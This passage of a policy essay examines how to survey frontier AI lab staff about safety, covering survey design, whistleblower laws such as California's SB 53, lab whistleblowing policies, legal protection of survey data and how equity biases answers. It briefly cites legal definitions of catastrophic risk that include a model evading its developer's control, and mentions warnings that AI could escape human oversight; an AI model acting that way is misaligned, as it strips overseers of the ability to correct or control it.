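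An experiment would be more convincing. The organiser could get the lab's written permission for all staff to answer, then show it to a randomly chosen half at the start of the form and to the other half only after they submit their answers. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second skip the factual question, the ten-point gap estimates the effect of seeing the permission first. With 150 people in each half, the standard error of that gap would be about 3.4 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The experiment would be useless in a small safety team with six people in each half, because chance could easily produce a gap that large.

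Comparing current with former employees is a poor test of whether contracts silence staff, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. People who left may have done so because they disagreed with the company about safety, so they would be more critical even without a contract. They also no longer fear their manager and have no unvested equity to lose, so greater candour wouldn't show that contracts had been silencing their former colleagues. Former employees may also be describing a release from two years ago.

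Former employees may have signed more restrictive agreements than current employees. Before May 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit paperwork added a non-disparagement clause to the confidentiality duties that everyone already had. If both groups skip questions at the same rate, it could mean that contracts have no effect, or that the former employees' extra restrictions offset their greater freedom. Sockin and colleagues found that when states narrowed NDAs, ratings fell somewhat more among current workers than former ones, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

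An analyst would learn more by surveying the same former employees before and after a company releases them from a clause. Their reasons for leaving and most of what they knew about the lab would stay the same. OpenAI's memo of May 2024 created almost ideal conditions for such a study, but the first survey would have had to take place before the release, when the former employees weren't supposed to admit that the clause existed.

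## Whether the law protects a survey answer

A lab can't enforce every promise of silence. Some laws override a contract when an employee reports certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people, and forbid her employer from punishing her for it. A report that qualifies is called a protected disclosure. Each law sets conditions on who makes the report, what it covers, who receives it and what the employee believes about it. If the report fails any of these conditions, that law normally doesn't protect her, however serious the matter.

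Suppose a safety researcher works for a large lab in California. The lab's published safety framework requires it to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She sees from the logs that nobody ran the test before the last release. An outside nonprofit then surveys staff and asks whether the lab has skipped a required evaluation, and she answers yes. She will need legal protection only if someone works out that the answer was hers.

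### California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. Under the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a breach of a statute or regulation. She can take it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry.

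Until recently a skipped AI evaluation would seldom have qualified, because no law required the lab to run it. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, a lab that ignores its framework now breaks state law, and any employee can report that to the authorities. Skipping a test that only an internal checklist called for would probably still be legal.

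Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, warned California against protecting only reports that a company had violated its own policies, because that would give companies a reason to write weaker policies. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by also protecting some reports of danger where nobody has broken a rule.

That extra protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute, as published by FindLaw, lets them report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Its definitions limit catastrophic risk to certain kinds of incident, such as a model evading its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI thinks "covered employee" could mean a large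 share of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team. A researcher who tests models for bioweapons risk would probably qualify under either reading.

Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that it isn't clear whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress, or whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one.

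The researcher in the example is an employee, she is reporting a breach of the law, and the logs give her reasonable cause to believe it happened. But the nonprofit isn't on either list of recipients, so California probably wouldn't protect her if she said in the survey that the lab had skipped the test, though it would if she told the state's Attorney General.

If the lab runs the survey and an employee's answers go to her manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, answering could be a protected disclosure. She might therefore have a stronger legal claim over answers her employer reads than over answers it is never supposed to see. Answering a survey run by a government agency should also qualify.

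Section 1102.5 could still help her if managers discovered her survey answer and fired her because they expected her to go to the authorities next. It forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes an employee "may disclose" information to an agency. She would have to show that this was why they fired her.

Retaliation is often hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says it fired her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

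SB 53 makes such a case easier for the employee. She must show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. But these rules cover a survey answer only if it was a protected disclosure. To bring any claim over an anonymous answer, she would also have to admit that it was hers.

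Neither law clearly covers contractors, whom labs often use for safety testing. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the $10,000 civil penalty would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, although a successful lawsuit could cost more. Unlike the section that SB 53 added, section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, and a lab might claim that its testing procedures qualify.

Congress may also change California's rules. The proposed FRONTIER Act would set federal safety duties for developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says it would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only less stringent state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). SB 53 remains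 in force.

### Securities regulators and working conditions

A skipped test could also be a securities matter, for example if the lab had told investors that it ran the test. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to do so (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*).

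The SEC has applied this rule to contracts that nobody had tried to enforce. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) describes the SEC's 2015 case against KBR, an engineering company whose confidentiality wording employees could have read as a ban on contacting the SEC. The SEC did not allege that the wording had silenced anyone, but KBR settled and agreed to rewrite it. The rule isn't limited to listed companies. According to the National Law Review, a federal court in New York rejected a challenge to the rule's application to any "person".

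The rule protects only communication with SEC staff, so it doesn't make a survey answer lawful. It also limits what a survey organiser can ask of respondents, because organisers count as "persons" under the rule. An organiser who made respondents promise not to discuss the survey's subject with anyone else might be impeding them from going to the SEC. The consent form should state that respondents remain free to contact any regulator.

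Laws on working conditions are much more promising because they don't always specify who must receive the information. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 232.5*, an employer can't require staff to keep quiet about working conditions or punish them for disclosing such information. A researcher who tells an outside survey that her manager punishes people for raising concerns has a good argument that this law covers her. It probably wouldn't cover her answer about the skipped test, because that answer is mainly about the lab's product. The law also doesn't permit employees to disclose proprietary information or trade secrets without the employer's consent.

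Federal labour law gives similar but less complete protection. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and the Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this can include appeals to people outside the company. However, the Act excludes supervisors, and an employee who answers a survey alone may not count as acting together with others. Colleagues who agreed to answer a survey in order to improve their workplace would have a stronger claim.

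So the law gives the most protection to the answers that already carried the least contractual risk. An employee can have some confidence that she is protected when she rates how safe she feels, but she has much less protection when she reports what the lab did.

### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors, former workers and shareholders. To qualify, they must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, so a skipped test could well be a breach.

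A person in Europe can report through her employer's channel or directly to a public authority. The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, has run an encrypted reporting tool since November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still exchange messages with the officials handling their report. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool too, but she probably couldn't rely on European employment law if her lab then fired her.

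Unlike the Californian laws, the Directive sometimes protects people who go public. It does so if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report in time, if the person has reasonable grounds to think there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed.

A confidential survey doesn't fit neatly into any of these options. The organiser isn't a public authority, and a confidential answer isn't a public disclosure, which the Directive defines as making information available in the public domain. A worker who met the conditions for public disclosure could therefore have more protection if she posted her evidence online than if she gave it to a researcher who would publish only a percentage. A court might be reluctant to accept that result, but a survey organiser shouldn't promise respondents that a court would protect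 them.

### The pending federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give AI workers across the United States similar protection, but it has not become law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that it was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

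The bill would cover contractors and former employees, and would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even when the company had broken no law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights. But Bullock and Arnold note that the bill protects reports to government officials or within the company, not to the media or watchdog groups, so it would not protect answers to a nonprofit's survey.

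| Law | Could the skipped test qualify? | Who may receive the information | Does an outside survey organiser count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Yes, if skipping it broke a law | Agencies, managers, staff who can investigate | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered staff who can investigate | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Only as evidence of a securities violation | SEC staff | No |
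| California section 232.5 | Probably not | No recipient specified | Yes, but only for working conditions |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if skipping it broke the AI Act | Employers, authorities and sometimes the public | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Perhaps | Government officials, the company | No |

Legislators have reasons to keep these lists short. Bullock and Arnold argue that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Reporting channels also serve a different purpose from surveys. A reporting channel exists so that someone can act on a particular case, and one well-documented report may be enough. A survey estimates how common something is, so it needs many answers but little detail in each.

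Suppose six of 200 respondents, or 3%, say that their lab skipped a required test. They could be reporting six separate failures or the same one. An investigator would need names, dates and logs to find out which, and the survey's organiser would be wise not to collect these.

### What company policies promise

Labs can promise more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several of them about their whistleblowing policies for its AI Safety Index. Four labs gave detailed answers:

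| Lab | Does the policy explicitly cover breaches of the lab's safety framework? | Protection for anonymous reports | Protection for going outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Technical measures, plus confidentiality for named reports | "Full" |
| Anthropic | Yes | Technical measures, plus confidentiality for named reports | "Full" |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Technical measures | "Full" |
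| xAI | No, only breaches of law | Allowed, with no technical measures specified | Only for reports to a competent regulator |

OpenAI's answer of "full" may not cover survey responses. The question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outside parties, but it asked only about disclosures made when internal channels were unavailable, conflicted or had failed to resolve a serious concern. Answering a routine survey isn't a last resort of that kind. OpenAI also added a note to its answer, which describes protection only for disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws.

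The answers about retaliation have a similar weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies set out disciplinary consequences for people who retaliate, but none of the four said its policy specified a remedy for the victim, such as compensation or reinstatement.

The Future of Life Institute also asked whether the companies' agreements contained clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. It recorded three answers. One was that there were no such restrictions, and the other two were that clauses limited only public disclosure and left staff free to speak internally or to regulators. A confidential answer to an outside nonprofit is not public, internal or made to a regulator, so even a well-meaning lab might disagree with an employee about whether she could give one.

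In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had published only a summary and said it would share more. OpenAI later updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps, according to The Information. The publication also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

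Written policies do little if staff distrust them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for labs to publish their policies, describes interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know or understand their company's reporting system. Some of the AI employees AIWI heard from suspected that reporting a concern would be useless or even a trap. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report. AIWI is campaigning for better policies and does not say how many people it interviewed, so this is evidence that the fear exists, but not of how common it is.

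SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably identify some of the people who use it, especially if few employees have access, and that the law doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. Surveys of small groups carry the same risk of identification.

### Written permission

A lab can fill the legal gap most quickly by giving staff written permission to answer a named survey. The lab would promise not to treat an answer as a breach of any confidentiality or non-disparagement duty, not to retaliate, and not to try to identify respondents. Someone with authority to waive those duties would have to sign the permission.

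The permission should apply to former employees as well as current ones, and the lab shouldn't be able to withdraw it for answers already given. It could cover every rating and yes-or-no question while excluding model weights, source code and unpublished training methods. A lab worried about its secrets could also exclude the comment box. The organiser would then lose some explanations, but the researcher could still say that the lab had skipped a test.

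The lab's permission can't waive duties that its staff owe to others, such as a customer whose data they have seen. A dismissed employee would also be relying on a promise rather than a statute, so she would have to argue that the lab had broken a contract or misled her, without the favourable burden of proof in SB 53.

The biggest problem is that labs can refuse permission. Suppose six labs have equally large staffs, and 10% of employees at three of them know of a skipped test, compared with 30% at the other three. If only the first three give permission, the survey reports 10%, when the true figure across all six is 20%. Publishing the names of labs that refused would at least warn readers, and might embarrass some labs into agreeing.

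### Sending serious answers to a legal recipient

An organiser could also help respondents report serious concerns to a recipient the law recognises. In California, covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline for reports under SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. European staff could use the AI Office's reporting tool.

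The organiser should let the respondent decide whether to make the report. If she forwarded an answer without asking, she would break the promise of confidentiality, and it isn't clear that a law protecting an employee's disclosure to an agency would cover one passed on by someone else. Forwarding answers would also turn the survey into a reporting channel. People willing to contribute to a percentage but not to start an investigation would then have a reason to answer no.

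A better design would show everyone the same list of contacts at the end of the form, whatever they answered. If the list appeared only after a "yes", anyone who saw it on a colleague's screen would learn her answer. Any report to those contacts should go through a separate system, so that nobody can link it to the survey.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's external channels are not required to keep reports anonymous or confidential. Reporting to the Attorney General also doesn't protect a survey answer the researcher has already given. If the lab fired her, it could claim that her breach of the NDA in the survey was an independent reason for doing so. Written permission would remove that argument, so the two measures work better together.

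### Keeping the data out of court

Even if the lab has consented, someone could ask a court to order the organiser to hand over the answers. It might be a prosecutor, a person suing the lab over harm from a model, or the lab itself in a dispute with a former employee.

A promise of confidentiality did not stop a court from ordering Boston College to hand over research interviews. Between 2001 and 2006, its Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. Researchers promised interviewees that their tapes would stay sealed until their deaths. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed interviews for British authorities investigating a 1972 murder. A federal appeals court rejected the researchers' claim that academic freedom protected the tapes, though in 2013 it cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11. The college's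 agreement with the project's director had limited confidentiality to what American law allowed, but the forms interviewees signed omitted that limit.

The National Institutes of Health and some other US federal agencies issue Certificates of Confidentiality for some kinds of research. A certificate forbids researchers to reveal a participant's identifiable, sensitive information in legal proceedings without that person's consent. Federally funded health studies that collect such information often receive one automatically, and privately funded ones can apply. A survey about whether a lab skips safety tests would probably struggle to qualify because it isn't health research. Legislators could create an equivalent for research on AI safety.

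A closer model is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, under which hospitals and their staff can send information about errors to registered patient safety organisations. Courts generally can't obtain these reports or admit them as evidence, and a hospital can't punish an employee for making one in good faith. A similar law for AI could register approved survey organisers, which would give outside surveys the legally recognised recipient they currently lack.

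A shield could help labs hide evidence from people they had harmed. The patient-safety law limits this risk by protecting the report but not the original records. A patient's lawyer can't demand what a nurse told the safety organisation, but can still demand the patient's chart. Under a similar shield for surveys, a court could order a lab to produce its test logs, but couldn't make the survey organiser reveal which researcher had said that a test was missing.

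Without such a law, organisers can protect respondents only by holding less information. They can avoid collecting names, drop identifying details that the analysis doesn't need, and delete individual answers on a schedule fixed before the survey starts. They have to do this before anyone takes legal action, because destroying records after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

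## What equity does to answers

Most respondents will own part of the company that the questions are about. A critical answer could therefore cost them money without any breach of contract, even if the lab gives written permission and the organiser deletes the raw data on schedule.

### What staff own and when they can sell it

Anthropic gives its staff stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once the employee meets certain conditions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), Anthropic had options outstanding on 1.77 billion shares at the end of September 2026, at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus 1.03 billion RSUs. At Anthropic's November IPO price of $83 a share, these were worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Deducting the cost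 of exercising the options lowers the average by about $1 million. The typical employee probably has far less, because early employees tend to hold the most, and some of the options probably belong to people who have left.

Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). Vesting also depended on the company going public, which it has now done. The chief financial officer received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. An employee on that schedule would keep nothing if they left after 11 months and 27% if they left after 13.

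Before Anthropic's listing, staff could sell their shares only when the company arranged a sale. In April 2026 it ran a tender offer, and selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The listing price seven months later was more than three times as high. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including options and restricted stock, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports.

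Anthropic staff still can't sell their shares freely. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results early in 2027. After that, most will have to set the number of shares, price and date in advance, many at least 60 days before the sale. So an employee who expects a survey to embarrass Anthropic can't simply sell her shares before it comes out, even if they have all vested.

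OpenAI is still private. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that at the start of December it was struggling to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after hoping in September for at least $1.4 trillion. It has also postponed its listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that its sales are behind plan. Many of OpenAI's staff are presumably waiting for the listing to turn their equity into cash, so they may feel that this is an especially bad time for an embarrassing survey.

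New OpenAI employees once had to stay six months before any of their equity vested. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was ending this rule, partly so that new employees would take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares. OpenAI's managers evidently thought unvested equity could make people cautious at work.

Google DeepMind pays its staff in shares of its parent company, Alphabet. The shares also vest in instalments, but employees can then sell them on the stock market except when company rules forbid trading. DeepMind is only one part of Alphabet, so an unfavourable survey about its safety work would probably affect the share price less than a similar one would affect Anthropic's. An employee dismissed from DeepMind would still normally lose any unvested shares.

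### Four mechanisms

Equity can make a survey's results too favourable in four ways:

- An employee gives a false answer, or none, to protect the share price.
- She does so because she fears that the company will identify and dismiss her before her equity vests.
- Motivated belief makes her sincerely confident that the company is safe.
- The company attracts optimists. People who expect an AI company to succeed are more willing to take part of their pay in its shares, and people who think its work is reckless may never apply.

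An employee with a motivated belief answers honestly, and so does an optimist who held the same views before she joined. If optimists are over-represented on the staff, a survey can accurately measure what employees think and still be a poor guide to whether the lab is safe.

### An employee with $2 million unvested

Some rough arithmetic helps to compare the two mechanisms that involve deliberate caution. Take an employee with $2 million of unvested equity who is deciding whether to give a critical answer. Assume that a bad survey result would reduce the company's value by 1%, and that there is a one in 200 chance that her answer decides whether the result is bad. The expected cost to her through the share price is

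$2,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/200 = $100

Now assume there is a 1% chance that the company identifies her and dismisses her for the answer. The expected cost of that is

$2,000,000 × 0.01 = $20,000

On these assumptions, fear of dismissal gives her 200 times as much reason to stay quiet as concern for the share price. The two reasons would be equally strong only if her chance of being identified and dismissed were one in 20,000.

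The numbers are invented, but the assumed 1% fall in the share price looks too large, at least for Anthropic. One per cent of its value at listing is $15 billion, a large loss for a staff survey to cause. Staff would also have trouble noticing a 1% effect, since the shares fell 13% on their first day, from an opening price of $111.50 to a close of about $97.17, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

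Dismissal could cost her well under $2 million if another lab hired her and gave her new equity. But a new employer may not fully replace shares that have risen a lot. Shares worth $2 million at Anthropic's listing price were worth about $620,000 at April's tender offer price. If a rival matched the April value, she would still lose almost $1.4 million.

The share price matters much more in a small survey. When Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff thought Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, one "yes" would have broken the unanimity. If a respondent expects everyone else to say no and thinks the company needs a unanimous answer, she will be certain that her answer is decisive, so the expected cost to her of a "yes" through the share price is the full $20,000.

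She may also care about her colleagues' money. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of Anthropic's staff equity by about $2.3 billion, so a one in 200 chance of causing that fall is an expected loss of $11.6 million to other people. Even if she gave a colleague's dollar a thousandth of the weight she gave her own, that loss would matter to her as much as losing $11,600 herself. Plans to donate equity can add to this pressure. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, and an employee with similar plans might see a lower share price as a loss to good causes. But if she gives any weight to strangers' interests, she also has to consider the people an unsafe model might harm.

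So for a selfish employee in a large survey, most of equity's influence depends on whether someone can identify her. An anonymous survey that she trusts removes the $20,000 cost but not the $100 one. It also doesn't remove her loyalty to colleagues, correct a motivated belief or include the pessimists who never joined the lab.

### Evidence from other companies and from experiments

Researchers have not measured how equity affects survey answers at a frontier lab. The closest evidence on whether equity keeps employees silent comes from companies that misreported their finances. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were also less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

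The pattern is consistent with options discouraging whistleblowing, but the researchers couldn't assign options at random. A fast-growing company might grant many options and have no whistleblowers because its staff are content. The result also probably overstates how much equity would affect survey answers. A whistleblower with documents can lower the share price alone, and she often has to give her name. In terms of the $2 million example, she is likely to be both decisive and identified, while a respondent to a large anonymous survey is unlikely to be either.

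*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company, in which employees bet on matters such as whether a project would finish on time. The markets were generally accurate, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower than that of the companies' own experts. But Google's markets had an optimistic bias, towards outcomes that were good for Google. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) had earlier found that this bias was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's share price was rising.

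This is one of the more relevant findings for AI labs because it concerns technical staff with equity making forecasts about their own employer. The link with the share price suggests that the staff's wealth affected their judgement, although a rising price can also put people in a good mood. The stronger bias among new employees could be due to selection or inexperience. Either would matter at Anthropic, where most staff are fairly new because the workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026.

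A survey could easily be more biased than Google's prediction markets were. Traders in those markets could win prizes for being right, the more experienced ones bet against the optimists, and the bias shrank over time. Survey respondents lose nothing by being overoptimistic, and their answers count as much as careful ones.

Neither Google study shows whether owning shares changes what people believe, because employees chose to join the company. Jha and Shayo (2019) avoided this problem in *Valuing Peace* by assigning ownership at random. Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave some of about 1,300 voters small holdings of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. The people who received assets shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process, though the holdings were much too small to give anyone a financial reason to vote that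 way. Jha and Shayo concluded that owning and trading the assets made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

If a small holding can change someone's vote within weeks, a stake worth millions of dollars could plausibly change how an employee sees the company. But ownership made these voters more alert to a danger. Lab staff might similarly become more worried about accidents that would hurt the company, such as a model breaking into another firm's systems. There is less reason to expect them to become more worried about harms that would fall mostly on outsiders.

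In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) ran experiments in which people received information about the quality of goods, some of which they owned. Owners reacted more strongly than non-owners to the same news, becoming more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. People paid more attention to news about goods they owned and read too much into it, but they judged goods they didn't own fairly accurately.

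If lab employees react like this, equity would make their answers less stable, not always more favorable. Survey results would be too positive just after a successful launch and too negative just after a serious incident. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's shares fell below the listing price at one point and had climbed to 45% above it by early December, so the timing of a survey could matter a good deal. However, the people in these experiments had little money at stake and no career, colleagues or mission tied to what they owned. Such stakes could well make someone resist bad news about her employer, even if she would readily accept bad news about a mug.

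### Which answers help the share price

It's easy to say which answer to a culture question is good for shareholders. It's harder to say for capability questions, because investors want impressive models but not the expense and delay of extra safeguards.

| Question | Answer most likely to support the share price |
|---|---|
| Can you raise a safety concern without penalty? | Yes |
| How much faster do you work with the model? | Much faster |
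| Has the model crossed a threshold that requires costly safeguards? | No |
| Could AI cause a catastrophe within ten years? | Unclear |

The same employee could therefore have a financial reason to exaggerate in one answer and understate in the next. Anthropic's staff have reported large productivity gains from models that most of them thought could not replace a junior researcher. Both answers can be true, since a tool can be very useful without doing a whole job. But both also benefit the company, so giving both doesn't show that the staff were unbiased.

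An organiser could test for this by telling a randomly chosen half of respondents that a "yes" to the threshold question would trigger new safeguards, and not telling the rest. If respondents want to spare the company the expense, those told about the safeguards should say "no" more often. If equity is the reason, the gap should be wider among people with a lot of unvested equity. The test would need hundreds of respondents, and it would not detect this bias in people who already know what the threshold is for, who may be most of a lab's safety staff.

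Warnings about catastrophe are the hardest to interpret. They could lead to regulation that slows the company, but they also imply that its product is extremely powerful. An investor who hears that AI might escape human control may conclude that the technology will soon be very valuable.

### Staff who spoke out in 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that equity does not reliably keep lab staff quiet. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter about the pace of automated AI development. Business Today reported that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". In September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying of the two labs, "Neither company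 is acting responsibly." NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic then supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A New York Times article carried by The Irish Times reports similar public statements by a safety researcher at OpenAI and an employee of Google DeepMind.

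These statements are good evidence against the strongest version of motivated belief. Hubinger and Marks have worked at a company whose shares were about to become extremely valuable, and they still did not conclude that its technology was safe. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people often hold the most equity, so if motivated belief were the only influence, they would be less concerned. But Nolan quotes no figures from Marks to support the remark. Senior staff also know more, have usually vested more of their equity and would be harder to dismiss.

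The letter is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of signatures. Business Today lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of its programming tool, Claude Code, among the signatories. An employee who signs the same letter as her chief executive is unlikely to be fired for it, and she is asking for government action rather than accusing her employer. Signing may also have become routine. The Irish Times reports that some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

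The signatories were also self-selected. Even if all 1,300 had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about a quarter of its current staff, and they came from several companies. We can't assume everyone else was satisfied, since people leave letters unsigned for many reasons, including never having seen them. The letter shows that at least 1,300 people were willing to put their names to this request, but not what share of lab staff agree with it.

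There is also little sign that such warnings hurt Anthropic's value. In early October, a month after Coxon's resignation, prospective investors still thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion. The Paypers reports that they lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares. Anthropic's prospectus also warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. If Anthropic can tell prospective investors this, a named employee can probably say it without much risk to her shares. Saying that Anthropic had skipped a particular safety test would be much riskier, but none of the statements described here made such a claim.

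Coxon's case is more persuasive because he criticised specific companies and apparently gave up money to leave, but he is only one person. His colleagues' reaction may be more relevant to surveys. The Irish Times quotes a message from one Anthropic employee in a group chat: "It’s what we’ve all been saying". Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". At least some staff had been saying privately what they wouldn't say in public, even though their chief executive had signed a letter on the same subject. A survey would detect this only if answering it felt more like writing in the group chat than making a public statement.

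The messages don't show that equity was the reason for the silence. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme. People without equity could have the same fear.

Resignations like Coxon's also make a lab look better in later surveys. Imagine that 40 of a lab's 200 researchers, or 20%, think its work is reckless, and ten of them resign. The next survey will find 30 critics among 190 researchers, or 16%, although nobody has changed their mind. Unvested equity partly offsets this by giving critics a reason to stay. An organiser can show roughly how large the effect is by publishing how many people have left since the last survey and asking them the same questions.

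### Reducing the bias

It is hard to isolate the influence of equity by comparing staff who have vested most of theirs with staff who haven't, because the two groups differ in other ways. People with vested equity have usually been at the company longer, know more about it and have chosen not to leave.

A sharper comparison would be between staff just before and just after a large block of their equity vests. If most staff have the same schedule as Anthropic's chief financial officer, someone who joined 11 months ago has vested nothing and someone who joined 13 months ago has vested about a quarter. The two should otherwise be much alike. An organiser could ask only whether the respondent had been there for 10 to 12 months, 12 to 14 months, or some other length of time. If the 12-to-14-month group is noticeably more critical than the 10-to-12-month group, equity is the likely reason.

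Anthropic might just be large enough for this comparison. Its headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, or by nearly 280 people a month. With two months of recruits on each side of the vesting date and a 31% response rate, each group would have about 170 respondents. If around 20% of them were critical, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4 points, so only a gap of more than 8 points could be distinguished from chance. The true effect could easily be smaller, particularly since three-quarters of the equity is still unvested after that date. A safety team would have far too few recruits.

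Organisers can also reduce the effect of wishful thinking by asking staff what they have seen. Hopes about the company can influence how staff answer "Is the lab careful enough?", whereas "In the past six months, did you see a required evaluation finish after the launch decision?" has a definite answer. Such questions can conflict with confidentiality agreements, so the organiser would need the lab's written permission.

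Another approach is to reward people for telling the truth. This seems impossible when nobody can check the answers, but Prelec (2004) found a way to do it in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Her score for her own answer is

log(share who gave that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. She gets a second score for the accuracy of her predictions. The method therefore rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected.

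Suppose 30% of staff report seeing a safety test cut short, but the average prediction was 15%. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. If the average prediction for "no" was 85%, each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19.

This favours honesty because people's own experience affects what they expect of others. Someone who has seen a test cut short has more reason than her colleagues to think it happens often. She should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, which makes "yes" her best answer. Someone who has never seen it happen should reason the same way about "no".

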